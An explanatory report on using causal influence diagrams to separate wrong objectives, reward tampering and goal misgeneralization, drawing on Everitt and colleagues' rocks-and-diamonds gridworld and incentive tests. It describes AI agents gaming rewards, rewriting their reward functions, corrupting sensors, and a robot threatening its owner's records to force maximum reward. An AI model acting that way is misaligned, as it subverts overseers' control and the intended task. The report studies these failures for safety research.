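# Using Causal Diagrams to Separate Failures of the Objective, the Reward Signal and the Learned Goal

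## The three kinds of failure and the diagrams used to separate them

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem that shows what a decision-maker can observe, what its choice can affect, and which quantity it maximises. AI safety researchers use these diagrams, together with the structural causal models behind them, to work out how a system trained on rewards can go wrong. The designers may have written down the wrong objective, the system may have interfered with the process that computes its reward, or training may have given it a goal other than the one the reward expressed. These failures often look the same from outside, with a capable system doing very well at something nobody asked for. But they need different remedies, because a better reward function is little help if the system can overwrite it.

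### Reinforcement learning

Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its policy (its way of choosing actions) to collect more reward over time. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $S_t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$, and a transition function $T(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they stay the same over time. A reward function gives each state a reward $R_t$. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a small grid world in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its reward at each step is the number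 of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

An MDP comes with the assumption that the designer can choose rewards so that collecting the most reward means doing the task. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption, so they need additional terms. The intended objective is what the designer wants done. The implemented reward function is the program or learned model that computes the reward, and its reward input is the information it receives about the world. The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent.

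### Where a failure can sit

The boat-racing game CoastRunners is the usual example of a wrong objective. Researchers trained an agent on the in-game score, assuming the score would reflect whether it finished the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The scoring code worked as written. This is gaming, which means obtaining high observed reward from states that the implemented reward function scores wrongly, without altering the reward process.

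Such cases can occur even when designers are careful. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a stand-in reward "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all policies, only trivial pairs of reward functions meet that condition.

The reward process can fail even when the scoring rule is flawless. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves inside the game. An agent could use this bug to set its own score, which would make the score meaningless, though such an agent is so far hypothetical. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering, which means inappropriately influencing the implemented reward function or the feedback that trains it. They distinguish it from reward-input tampering ("RF-input tampering" in their paper), in which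 the agent leaves the function intact but corrupts its input. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore closes its eyes.

The learned goal can be wrong even when the objective and the reward process are both fine. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained in a 3D world to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that knew the order. In training, the agent received reward only for the correct order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. Goal misgeneralization is this competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new conditions, despite correct training feedback.

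That definition requires the agent to behave competently. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure to generalize but not a failure of the learned goal. The learned goal is the objective that best explains the policy's behaviour, and Shah and colleagues do not require the network to contain any representation of it.

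An older vocabulary divides failures into only two kinds. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider a trained model that itself searches for actions scoring well on some internal objective. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the objective that training optimises to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of matching the model's internal objective to that training objective. In their toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for either, because training gave it no reason to prefer one to the other. The scheme has no separate category for the reward process, so researchers have classed tampering sometimes as an outer alignment failure and sometimes as an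 inner one.

### How the labels overlap

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used "reward hacking" broadly, to cover both a robot that pours bleach down the drain because its reward tracks how much bleach it uses and a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score, which is often called wireheading. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, defined their term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and listed reward tampering among the challenges in solving it. A year later the reward tampering paper excluded gaming from tampering. Three of that paper's four authors had also co-written the 2020 post, so the change looks more like people narrowing a term once they needed it for a theorem than like a dispute.

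Other authors have not followed them. Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms, then divide them into flawed rewards and under-constrained environments. They call the boundary between the two "necessarily fuzzy". *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes reward hacking as "also known as specification gaming", but then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking, alongside reward tampering and wireheading.

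The sharpest disagreement is over how to classify tampering. Everitt and colleagues place their work on it wholly under outer alignment. They assume an agent that maximises observed reward. Such an agent can be expected to tamper if the set-up is badly designed, so the fault lies in the set-up. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization, and compares it to a bear that performs tricks for fish as a cub and simply takes the fish once grown. It starts from the goal the designers hoped to instil, and counts "make the reward number go up" as the wrong lesson. It also argues that this is the uniquely correct way to generalize for an agent serious about reward, which makes "misgeneralization" an odd name for it. Neither classification settles whether trained systems actually pursue reward.

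Different papers can classify the same case differently. Suppose a recommender system learns to influence its users' moods because emotional users click more. The reward tampering paper counts this, if it happens, as tampering by present-day algorithms. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe much the same behaviour as a kind of reward misspecification. They use "reward hacking" for optimising a misspecified objective and contrast it with misgeneralisation.

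Research on language models has added another distinction. The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that the phrase now covers both exploiting a flawed reward during training and cheating on a task set in the prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests that a program has to pass. A model may cheat on a prompted task even if no flawed training reward taught it to. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for training and "specification gaming" for deployment, which matches none of the earlier usages. The labels alone therefore do not show where a failure occurred. A diagram can show this more clearly because its author has to specify which variable went wrong.

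### A small diagram, built by hand

Suppose a vacuum robot makes one decision. It sees whether the floor is dirty or clean, then vacuums or waits, and receives a reward of 1 if the floor is clean afterwards. Vacuuming cleans a dirty floor only if the motor works ($M = 1$), which has probability 0.9.

| Node | Shape | Arrows in | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $S_1$, floor before (1 = dirty) | circle | none | 0 or 1, equally likely |
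| $A_1$, action (1 = vacuum) | square | dotted, from $S_1$ | none yet |
| $S_2$, floor after (1 = dirty) | circle | solid, from $S_1$ and $A_1$ | $S_1(1 - A_1 M)$ |
| $R_2$, reward | diamond | solid, from $S_2$ | $1 - S_2$ |

Squares are decisions, diamonds are utilities (the quantities the agent maximises) and circles are chance nodes, which cover everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence. The dotted arrow into the square is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it acts. The policy may depend only on that information. The arrows may not form a loop.

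Without the last column, the nodes and arrows are a causal influence diagram (CID). Adding the last column, with the probabilities, makes a structural causal influence model (SCIM). *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a SCIM as a CID plus a function for every node except the decisions and independent random noise for every node. The decision's rule stays blank because the agent chooses it. Filling it in with a policy, such as "vacuum if the floor is dirty", gives an ordinary structural causal model (SCM), in which each variable is computed by a function of its direct causes and its own noise. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utilities.

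Causal influence diagrams (CIDs) descend from the influence diagrams of decision analysis. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces the development from Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams to structural causal influence models (SCIMs) and to structural causal games, in which several agents can have their own decisions and utilities. CIDs remain in use, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which states its problem in them.

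### Interventions, counterfactuals and d-separation

An SCM lets us answer questions that we cannot answer from a table of correlations. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) give the example of an espresso machine. A barometer reading of zero is normally good evidence that the boiler has no pressure, but breaking the barometer so that it reads zero does not change the pressure. Pearl's do-operator distinguishes setting a variable's value (doing) from observing it (seeing). The operation $\text{do}(X = x)$ replaces the function that normally computes $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged.

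Under the policy "vacuum if dirty", the robot waits only on clean floors, so an observer who sees it waiting can be sure that the reward will be 1, or $P(R_2 = 1 \mid A_1 = 0) = 1$. If the robot is instead forced to wait, half the floors stay dirty, so $P(R_2 = 1 \mid \text{do}(A_1 = 0)) = 0.5$. A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with another function instead of a constant. Later models use soft interventions to represent changes of environment. Both kinds of intervention assume that one function can be changed while the rest stay the same, and this assumption about the world can be false.

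A counterfactual describes what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Suppose the floor was dirty, the robot vacuumed, and the floor stayed dirty. To work out whether waiting would have been any worse, we first infer the noise from what happened. The motor must have failed, so $M = 0$. We then set $A_1 = 0$, so that the robot waits, and recompute with the noise held fixed. The floor is still dirty and the reward is still 0, so vacuuming made no difference on that occasion, although in general forcing the robot to vacuum raises the chance of reward from 0.5 to 0.95.

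Counterfactuals can also be nested. *Agent Incentives* describes a recommender whose posts $D$ affect a user's clicks $U$ both directly and through the user's opinion $O$. The nested counterfactual $U_{O_d}$ is the clicks that the usual posts would get if the user's opinion had been formed by some other post $d$. It isolates the posts' influence through opinion, which matters when the designers are happy for posts to earn clicks but don't want them to change the user's opinion.

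The last tool, d-separation, is a way to read off a graph whether one variable can carry information about another once certain variables are known. It involves checking each path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A chain such as $S_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ carries information until the middle variable is known. Once we know the final state of the floor, its earlier state adds nothing about the reward. A fork such as $A_1 \leftarrow S_1 \to S_2$ behaves the same way, and this fork explains the difference between seeing the robot wait and making it wait. A collider, where two arrows meet, blocks information until the middle variable, or something that depends on it, is known. In $A_1 \to S_2 \leftarrow M$, the robot's action gives no information about its motor until someone looks at the floor or at the reward, which depends on the floor. If the robot vacuumed and left dirt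 behind, its motor is broken. If the known variables block every path, they d-separate the two variables, and learning one then gives no further information about the other.

### What the arrows claim

If no directed path runs from $X$ to $Y$ in a causal diagram, the modeller has asserted that $Y$ cannot causally depend on $X$, whatever the functions turn out to be. A directed path only permits dependence. If the motor never failed and the robot always vacuumed, the final state of the floor would not depend on its earlier state, but the arrow from $S_1$ to $S_2$ would still be correctly drawn. As the reward tampering paper stresses, a diagram alone can therefore rule out that an agent has something to gain by influencing a variable, but can never establish that it does.

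By that standard, the vacuum diagram excludes all the failures described above only because it leaves them out. The rule $R_2 = 1 - S_2$ is fixed and no arrow leads to it from the robot's action, so reward function tampering cannot happen. The reward depends on the floor itself and not on a camera image, so there is no reward input to corrupt. No node represents what the owner wanted, which might have included an unbroken vase. Whoever solves the diagram picks the policy that maximises expected reward, so the diagram cannot represent a robot that came out of training with some other goal.

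The diagrams use separate nodes for the intended objective, the implemented reward function and the trained policy's decision rule. (The decision rule is a mechanism variable, which represents how another node depends on its causes.) Gaming, tampering and goal misgeneralization then become claims about different parts of one graph, and a modeller can check some of them by looking for a path. But the modeller must first assume that what the designer wants has a definite value, that the reward process can be separated from the rest of the world, and that the trained policy behaves consistently enough to have a goal. The rest of this report is about how much the separate nodes clarify and how much these assumptions already settle.

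## Giving the intended objective and the reward signal their own variables

The vacuum robot's diagram has only one reward node, so it cannot represent the robot earning a high reward while doing the intended task badly. The first modelling step is to split that node into one for the intended objective and one for the reward signal. Tom Everitt and several co-authors did this in stages between 2017 and 2021, and their classification of some familiar cases changed during that time.

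### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, made the first split by adding one function to an ordinary MDP. A corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, is the tuple

$$\mu = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot R, C \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$, $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{R}$ are the sets of states, actions and possible rewards (numbers between 0 and 1), $T$ is the transition function, $\dot R$ is the true reward function and $C$ is the corruption function. In state $s$ the agent receives the observed reward

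$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In states where the reward channel works, $C_s$ returns its input unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

The boat that circles a lagoon fits the same definition, since its true reward there is 0 and its observed reward is high. An agent that hijacks its reward channel fits it too. In all these cases, a CRMDP specifies only that $C_s$ alters the reward in some states. The paper notes that one could drop $C$ and list $\hat R$ beside $\dot R$. The formalism can therefore express that the two rewards differ, but not whether a bad scoring rule, a broken sensor or a hijacked channel caused the difference.

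Even this coarse split is enough to prove that no agent can earn a high true reward in every world if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Suppose one world has true reward $\dot R$ and corruption $C_s(x)$, and a second has true reward $1 - \dot R$ and corruption $C_s(1 - x)$. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it earns $t - G$ in the second.

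Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the first world. The agent's regret, meaning its shortfall against the best policy for the world it is in, is $M - G$ in the first world. The best total in the mirror world is $t - m$, so its regret there is $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more. If we pick the first world so that $M - m$ is as large as possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. For example, the robot might leave the shower to bake cakes, but it can't rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

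Limiting the number of corrupt states does not help by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which only a few states are corrupt and the agent can never get trapped. An agent that maximises observed reward still loses close to the maximum possible reward per step in the long run. So does an agent that aims at true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about it, because its data are not enough to determine the true reward.

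It helps if the agent can learn about a state's reward while in a different state, which the paper calls decoupled feedback. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and in each state the agent is told that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. This report must be true, because both states would have to be corrupt for it to be false. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes each state's reward only in that state, so the same numbers let it rule out just one of the four possible reward functions. More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from any state known to be safe, or by majority vote among more than $2q$ states.

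### Locating the fault in the reward process

A model can show why the two rewards disagree only if it has nodes for the parts of the reward process. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) includes these nodes. In its graph, a human with a utility function $\dot u$ writes an initial reward function. At each later step, the current reward function maps an observation of the state to a reward signal. A green arrow runs from the agent's action to the state, and red arrows run from the action to the reward function, the observation and the reward signal. Green marks the influence the designer wanted, but arrows of both colours transmit influence in the same way.

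The graph comes with a checklist. For each function, the modeller asks whether its author could have got it wrong, whether something could mislead it, and whether the agent or anything else could modify it. For each signal, the questions are whether it could mislead and whether something could alter it. CoastRunners now counts as a misspecified reward function, and overwriting the reward in memory counts as a corrupted signal.

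If a person supplies the rewards by hand, the red arrows lead to the person instead. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose remote control is encrypted and locked to its owner's fingerprint. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. The arrow from the robot's action to the human represents this influence, which works without anyone touching the reward channel. In a third version, a reward predictor learns from human feedback, and a city's AI system finds that it can submit feedback to itself.

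The later reward tampering paper uses fewer nodes, which changes how some examples are classified even though the imagined behaviour is the same. Everitt and Hutter describe a system-administration program that raises its own reward by changing a variable in memory, and they classify this as corruption of the reward signal. The first version of the reward tampering paper, whose model has no arrow directly from the action to the signal, classifies it as reward function tampering. The classification of a self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived also changes, from "observation function misspecification" in 2018 to tampering with the reward input in 2021.

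### The reward function as a variable

The reward tampering paper's main step is to let the reward function change during an episode. Everitt and colleagues separate a fixed template $R$, which they call the reward functional, from a reward parameter $\Theta$ that fills in its blanks. Each setting of $\Theta$ gives a particular reward function. The model then needs three lines:

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

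$$R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta^*)$$

$$\Theta_{t+1} \sim P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta^*, S_t, A_t)$$

The first line gives the observed reward, using the implemented reward function $\Theta_t$. The second gives the intended reward, which the same state would earn under the intended reward function $\Theta^*$. Both lines use the same template and state, so the two rewards can differ only when $\Theta_t$ differs from $\Theta^*$.

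The third line describes how the implemented reward function changes, and each variable after the bar stands for an arrow in the graph:

- $\Theta_t \to \Theta_{t+1}$: the reward program mostly stays as it was.
- $\Theta^* \to \Theta_{t+1}$: the user knows what the task is meant to be and may correct the program.
- $S_t \to \Theta_{t+1}$ and $A_t \to \Theta_{t+1}$: the program runs on a computer somewhere in the world, and events there, including the agent's actions, can change it.

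The initial setting $\Theta_1$ depends only on $\Theta^*$. The designer tries to specify the intended reward function but may get it wrong. A wrong objective is therefore an error already present in $\Theta_1$, whereas reward function tampering requires the arrow from $A_t$ to $\Theta_{t+1}$.

That arrow alone does not make an influence improper, because the same update rule covers a user fixing a bug and an agent rewriting its own reward. Everitt and colleagues separate tampering, correction and accident by the source of the change, which works when the source is obvious. But if an agent persuades its user to change the reward function, the change comes from both of them, and someone has to decide whether the persuasion was legitimate before calling the change tampering.

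The model also has no arrow from $\Theta_t$ to the next state $S_{t+1}$, which amounts to assuming that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The paper mentions an exception from game theory, where players can read each other's source code. An agent may then need to change its reward function to make a good contract, because the other players react to the code itself.

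### Rocks and diamonds, with numbers

The paper's running example is a gridworld, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) defines as a two-dimensional grid of cells, like a chess board, where the agent always occupies one cell and can move to the four adjacent ones. The gridworld in this example contains three rocks, one diamond and a goal area in the top right. As before, the intended task is to push diamonds but not rocks into the goal area.

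Two further tiles hold the reward parameters $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$. Whenever the agent stands on one of them, that parameter flips between $+1$ and $-1$. At each step the observed reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The intended setting is $\Theta^* = (1, -1)$, with the diamond parameter first. The observed and intended rewards for a few states are then:

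| In the goal area | $\Theta_t$ | Observed reward $R_t$ | Intended reward $R^*_t$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 diamond | $(1, -1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 diamond, 1 rock | $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 diamond, 1 rock | $(1, 1)$ | 2 | 0 |
| 1 diamond, 3 rocks | $(1, 1)$ | 4 | −2 |

The second and third rows have the same objects in the same places and differ only in the rock parameter. That change raises the observed reward from 0 to 2, while the intended reward stays the same. An agent that maximises observed reward does best by flipping the rock parameter and then pushing everything it can into the goal area.

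Suppose instead that the agent never went near the tile, and that a programmer typed $+1$ for rocks by mistake. The last two rows would look the same, but the agent would be gaming a bad reward function rather than tampering with a good one. We need the history of $\Theta$ to tell the two cases apart. $\Theta_1$ differs from $\Theta^*$ in the programmer's case, whereas in the tampering case they are equal at first and one of the agent's actions later makes $\Theta$ differ from $\Theta^*$. A CRMDP would give both cases the same true and observed rewards.

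In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a version of the gridworld based on the puzzle game "Baba Is You", where words in the level state some of its rules and the player can push those words around. They defend the setup, which may look contrived, by arguing that real tampering has the same form, in that an action in the environment, such as hacking into the computer that stores the reward function, changes the agent's rewards. That seems right about the causal structure, but the gridworld makes the separation unusually easy because everyone can see which tiles hold the reward function.

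### When the reward function sees only an observation

So far the implemented reward function has read the state directly, which no physical reward function can do. The partially observed version of the model adds an observation $O_t$ and a second parameter:

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$$

$O$ is a fixed template again, and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the facts relevant to the task relate to what the reward function receives. The parameter can change with the previous $\Theta^O_t$, the state and the agent's action. The observed reward now depends on the record of observations and actions instead of the state:

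$$R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t, A_t; \Theta_t)$$

To keep the notation short, Everitt and colleagues let the agent and the reward function share a single observation.

In the matching gridworld, only the four tiles to the upper right of the agent are visible, and the reward depends on the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles now add a fake diamond or a fake rock to that view. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. If two fake diamonds cover empty goal tiles, the observed reward is 2 and the intended reward is 0. The reward function is intact and counted correctly, but the diamonds it counted were fake.

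The paper defines the parameter $\Theta^O_t$ relative to task-relevant features, with $S_t$ covering those features and anything else that $\Theta^O_t$ leaves out. It does so because a camera with a picture stuck in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the full state of the world is unchanged even though its relation to the diamonds has changed. The definition also has to allow some variation in $\Theta^O_t$, since an agent changes what it sees whenever it turns its head. Reward-input tampering means pushing $\Theta^O_t$ outside its intended range of variation.

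The model includes $\Theta^*$ as a standard against which $\Theta_t$ can be compared, but it has no equivalent node for observations, whose intended range exists only in the modeller's description. Reward-input tampering is also less clearly separate from gaming than reward function tampering is. Everitt and colleagues call it "a specific variety of gaming", in which a doctored input fools the reward function.

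### What the node Θ* assumes

No arrows lead into $\Theta^*$, so nothing the agent does in the model can change what the designer wants. Its value is sampled once from a prior distribution and stays the same for the whole episode. Everitt and colleagues state this assumption when they limit their analysis to learning "a fixed, intended task". The assumption is harmless when the task is moving diamonds, but a recommender system may change what its users want, and then there is no single $\Theta^*$ to compare the outcome with. The modeller has to choose whose wishes the node represents, and at what time.

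The second assumption is that one can express the task as a reward for each state, added up over time. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter had used a more general human utility function, which ranged over entire sequences of states. Someone who wants the diamond delivered without breaking a vase on the way cares about the route as well as the final arrangement. A reward over states can capture this preference if the modeller includes a record of broken vases in the state. The CRMDP paper notes that a larger state space can handle such cases.

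No information link runs from $\Theta^*$ to any decision, so the agent never observes it. The agent can learn about the intended task only through things that $\Theta^*$ affects, such as the initial reward function and the user's corrections. The mirror-world argument therefore still applies, and the agent cannot work out the intended task unless someone assumes a connection between that task and the data.

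An early notation list for the reward tampering paper defines $\Theta^*$ as "user preferences". A later one defines it as the intended reward function, which encourages execution of the intended task. Under the later definition, a reward function is the intended one if optimising it would lead an agent to do the task, and it need not match anything in the user's head. This is convenient, because the first reason Everitt and Hutter give why a written reward function is unlikely to match people's preferences is that people don't fully know them. The later definition also means that $\Theta^*$ need not be unique. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the 0 and −2 in the table show which state is worse, but the size of the gap is a matter of convention.

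The node still needs a definite intended task to refer to. If the designer has not decided whether a rock in the goal area matters, $R^*_t$ has no correct value. The model can represent this only by making $\Theta^*$ uncertain, which wrongly implies that an answer already exists but is unknown.

### Reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The arrows leaving the node for human preferences can also distinguish whole approaches to building AI systems. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws a range of safety proposals in one notation so that readers can compare them. Two of these sound alike because in both the agent has to learn what a human wants. In reward modelling, the agent trains a model of the reward on human feedback, such as ratings or demonstrations. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning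 (CIRL), the human and the agent act in the same environment and pursue the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward is, so the agent has to infer it from the human's actions.

Both diagrams contain a node $\Theta^H$ for the human's preferences, which plays the part of $\Theta^*$. For reward modelling the equations are

$$D_i = G(S_1, A_1, \ldots, S_i, A_i; \Theta^H)$$

$$R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \ldots, D_{i-1})$$

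where $D_i$ is the feedback at step $i$, $G$ is the process that generates it, and $M$ is the reward model trained on earlier feedback. Preferences reach the reward only by way of the data. In CIRL an arrow runs straight from $\Theta^H$ to the reward, so that $R_i = R(S_i; \Theta^H)$. The human's actions take the place of the feedback, but they influence the next state and not the reward, and the agent never sees the rewards at all.

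These arrows determine where an error can occur. In the reward modelling diagram, the agent's actions affect later feedback and the feedback affects the reward, so the reward itself can be wrong. In CIRL the reward is correct by construction, so any error must be in the agent's beliefs about it. In an example from the CRMDP paper, a CIRL agent misreads its supervisor's action as a wish to stay in some state and so overrates that state, which leaves the human no better off than if the reward itself were wrong.

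Everitt and colleagues acknowledge how much freedom they had in drawing these diagrams. Their plain MDP has one state node where the version with a modifiable reward function has two, and they describe the first as coarser-grained. They left out a node for the reward model for simplicity, which is legitimate because summing over its possible values leaves the other relationships intact. They had to keep $\Theta^H$ because it is the common cause of all the feedback, and without it the diagram could not represent why separate pieces of feedback agree.

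Later attempts to extend the comparison ran into difficulties. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents a causal influence diagram of an agent with a special safety layer, then notes that the diagram fits the baseline agent just as well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) reports that it was much harder than expected to draw "indifference methods", which are meant to stop an agent from caring whether certain events happen, such as someone changing its objective. Existing diagrams could show these methods in action but not in the structure of the graph, because a safety measure that changes only the functions inside the nodes leaves the arrows unchanged.

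## Reading an agent's incentives from a diagram

When a diagram has separate nodes for the state, the reward function and the reward, a modeller can often tell from the arrows alone which of them a capable agent would have reason to influence. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four kinds of incentive and give a graph-only test for each. The tests assume that the agent makes a single decision and follows an optimal policy. They can still be used for multi-step problems, because the single decision can be the choice of a whole policy for an MDP, or one step of a longer problem if the modeller fills in a policy for the later steps.

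Below, $D$ is the decision, $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is the set of variables the agent observes before making it, $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utilities, and $X$ is any other variable.

### Four incentives and their tests

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that recommends a calorie intake to improve its user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the program can't measure. It observes a step count from a fitness tracker and a walking distance that the tracker estimates from the step count.

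A variable has value of information if the agent could earn more by knowing it before deciding. To check this, we compare the best attainable expected utility $\mathcal{V}^*$ with and without an information link from $X$ to the decision:

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D})$$

The definition covers only variables that the decision does not affect, since a link to the decision from a variable it affects would create a loop. Here, physical activity and the step count have value of information, but the distance estimate has none because it adds nothing once the program has the step count.

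The graphical test uses d-separation. The graph admits value of information for $X$ if, after adding the link from $X$ to $D$, $X$ is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and all the other observations. An observation that fails this test is called nonrequisite, and an optimal policy can ignore it. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the graph. For the fitness program, this deletes the link from the distance estimate.

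A response incentive concerns which variables change the decision. A policy responds to $X$ if, for some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise, the intervention $\text{do}(X = x)$ changes what the agent does:

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

$X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. For example, designers may want a shutdown button to have one. The graph admits a response incentive on $X$ if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to $D$.

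A variable has value of control if the agent could earn more by choosing how that variable behaves. Formally, let the agent replace the function for $X$ with another function $g^X$ of the same inputs, and call the changed model $\mathcal{M}_{g^X}$. Then $X$ has value of control if some replacement raises the best attainable expected utility:

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^X}) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$$

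A variable $X$ has value of control if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. Physical activity has value of control because more of it improves fitness. The tracker's firmware also has it, because better firmware makes the step count more accurate and so allows a better recommendation. Controlling the distance estimate has no value because the estimate is of no use to the program.

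Value of control takes no account of whether the agent can influence $X$ at all. An instrumental control incentive does. It exists in a situation $\mathbf{pa}^D$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq 0$$

The nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility when the agent acts as it normally would, but $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) states explicitly that one such $d$ is enough. The test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

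| Incentive on $X$ | What it means | Path the graph must contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of information | Knowing $X$ would help | An open path from $X$ to a downstream utility, given $D$ and the other observations |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy reacts to $X$ | $X \to \dots \to D$ in the minimal reduction |
| Value of control | Setting $X$ would help | $X \to \dots \to U$ in the minimal reduction |
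| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's influence on $X$ matters to its utility | $D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$ |

### What a path proves

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if the graph lacks the required path, no model with that graph has the incentive, whatever functions and probabilities the modeller chooses. Completeness means that if the path is present, at least one model with that graph has the incentive, though the model that describes the real system may not have it.

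To prove the criterion for control incentives, first suppose that no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$. Then changing the decision never changes $X$, so $X_d = X$. If no directed path leads from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ never changes the utility. In both cases the difference in the definition is zero. For completeness, suppose a directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node $U$. Let every variable along it copy the one before, so that $U = D$, and set everything else to 0. If $D$ can be 0 or 1, the only optimal policy picks 1 and gets a utility of 1. If $X$ had instead taken the value it takes when the decision is 0, the utility would have been 0, so $X$ has a control incentive.

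The proof for response incentives shows why the nonrequisite links must be removed. Any optimal policy remains optimal if each nonrequisite observation it receives is replaced with one fixed, possible value, because those observations carry no further information about the utility. So at least one optimal policy ignores them, and a response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond.

None of the tests measures how strong an incentive is. Ward and colleagues discuss a system that learns from human ratings and could get better ratings by influencing the rater's preferences. One proposed remedy is to give the rater a helper system that points out errors and attempts at manipulation. This may make manipulation much harder, but the rater's preferences still lie on a path from the system's behaviour to its ratings. The graph therefore still admits the same control incentive, and it now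 also admits an incentive to deceive the helper.

### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that uses a program to predict its applicants' grades. The decision is the predicted grade and the utility is its accuracy. The program observes each applicant's gender and high school. The other arrows encode the assumptions that race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, education affects their actual grade, and the actual and predicted grades together determine accuracy. Gender affects none of these.

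High school is a requisite observation because it still carries information about accuracy, through education and the actual grade, when we already know the prediction and the applicant's gender. Gender is nonrequisite because both of its routes to accuracy are blocked once we know the prediction and the high school. One route runs through the prediction, which blocks it. The other runs from gender into the prediction and back out through high school. The prediction is a collider on that route, so knowing it opens the route there, but knowing the high school blocks the next step. The minimal reduction therefore removes gender's link.

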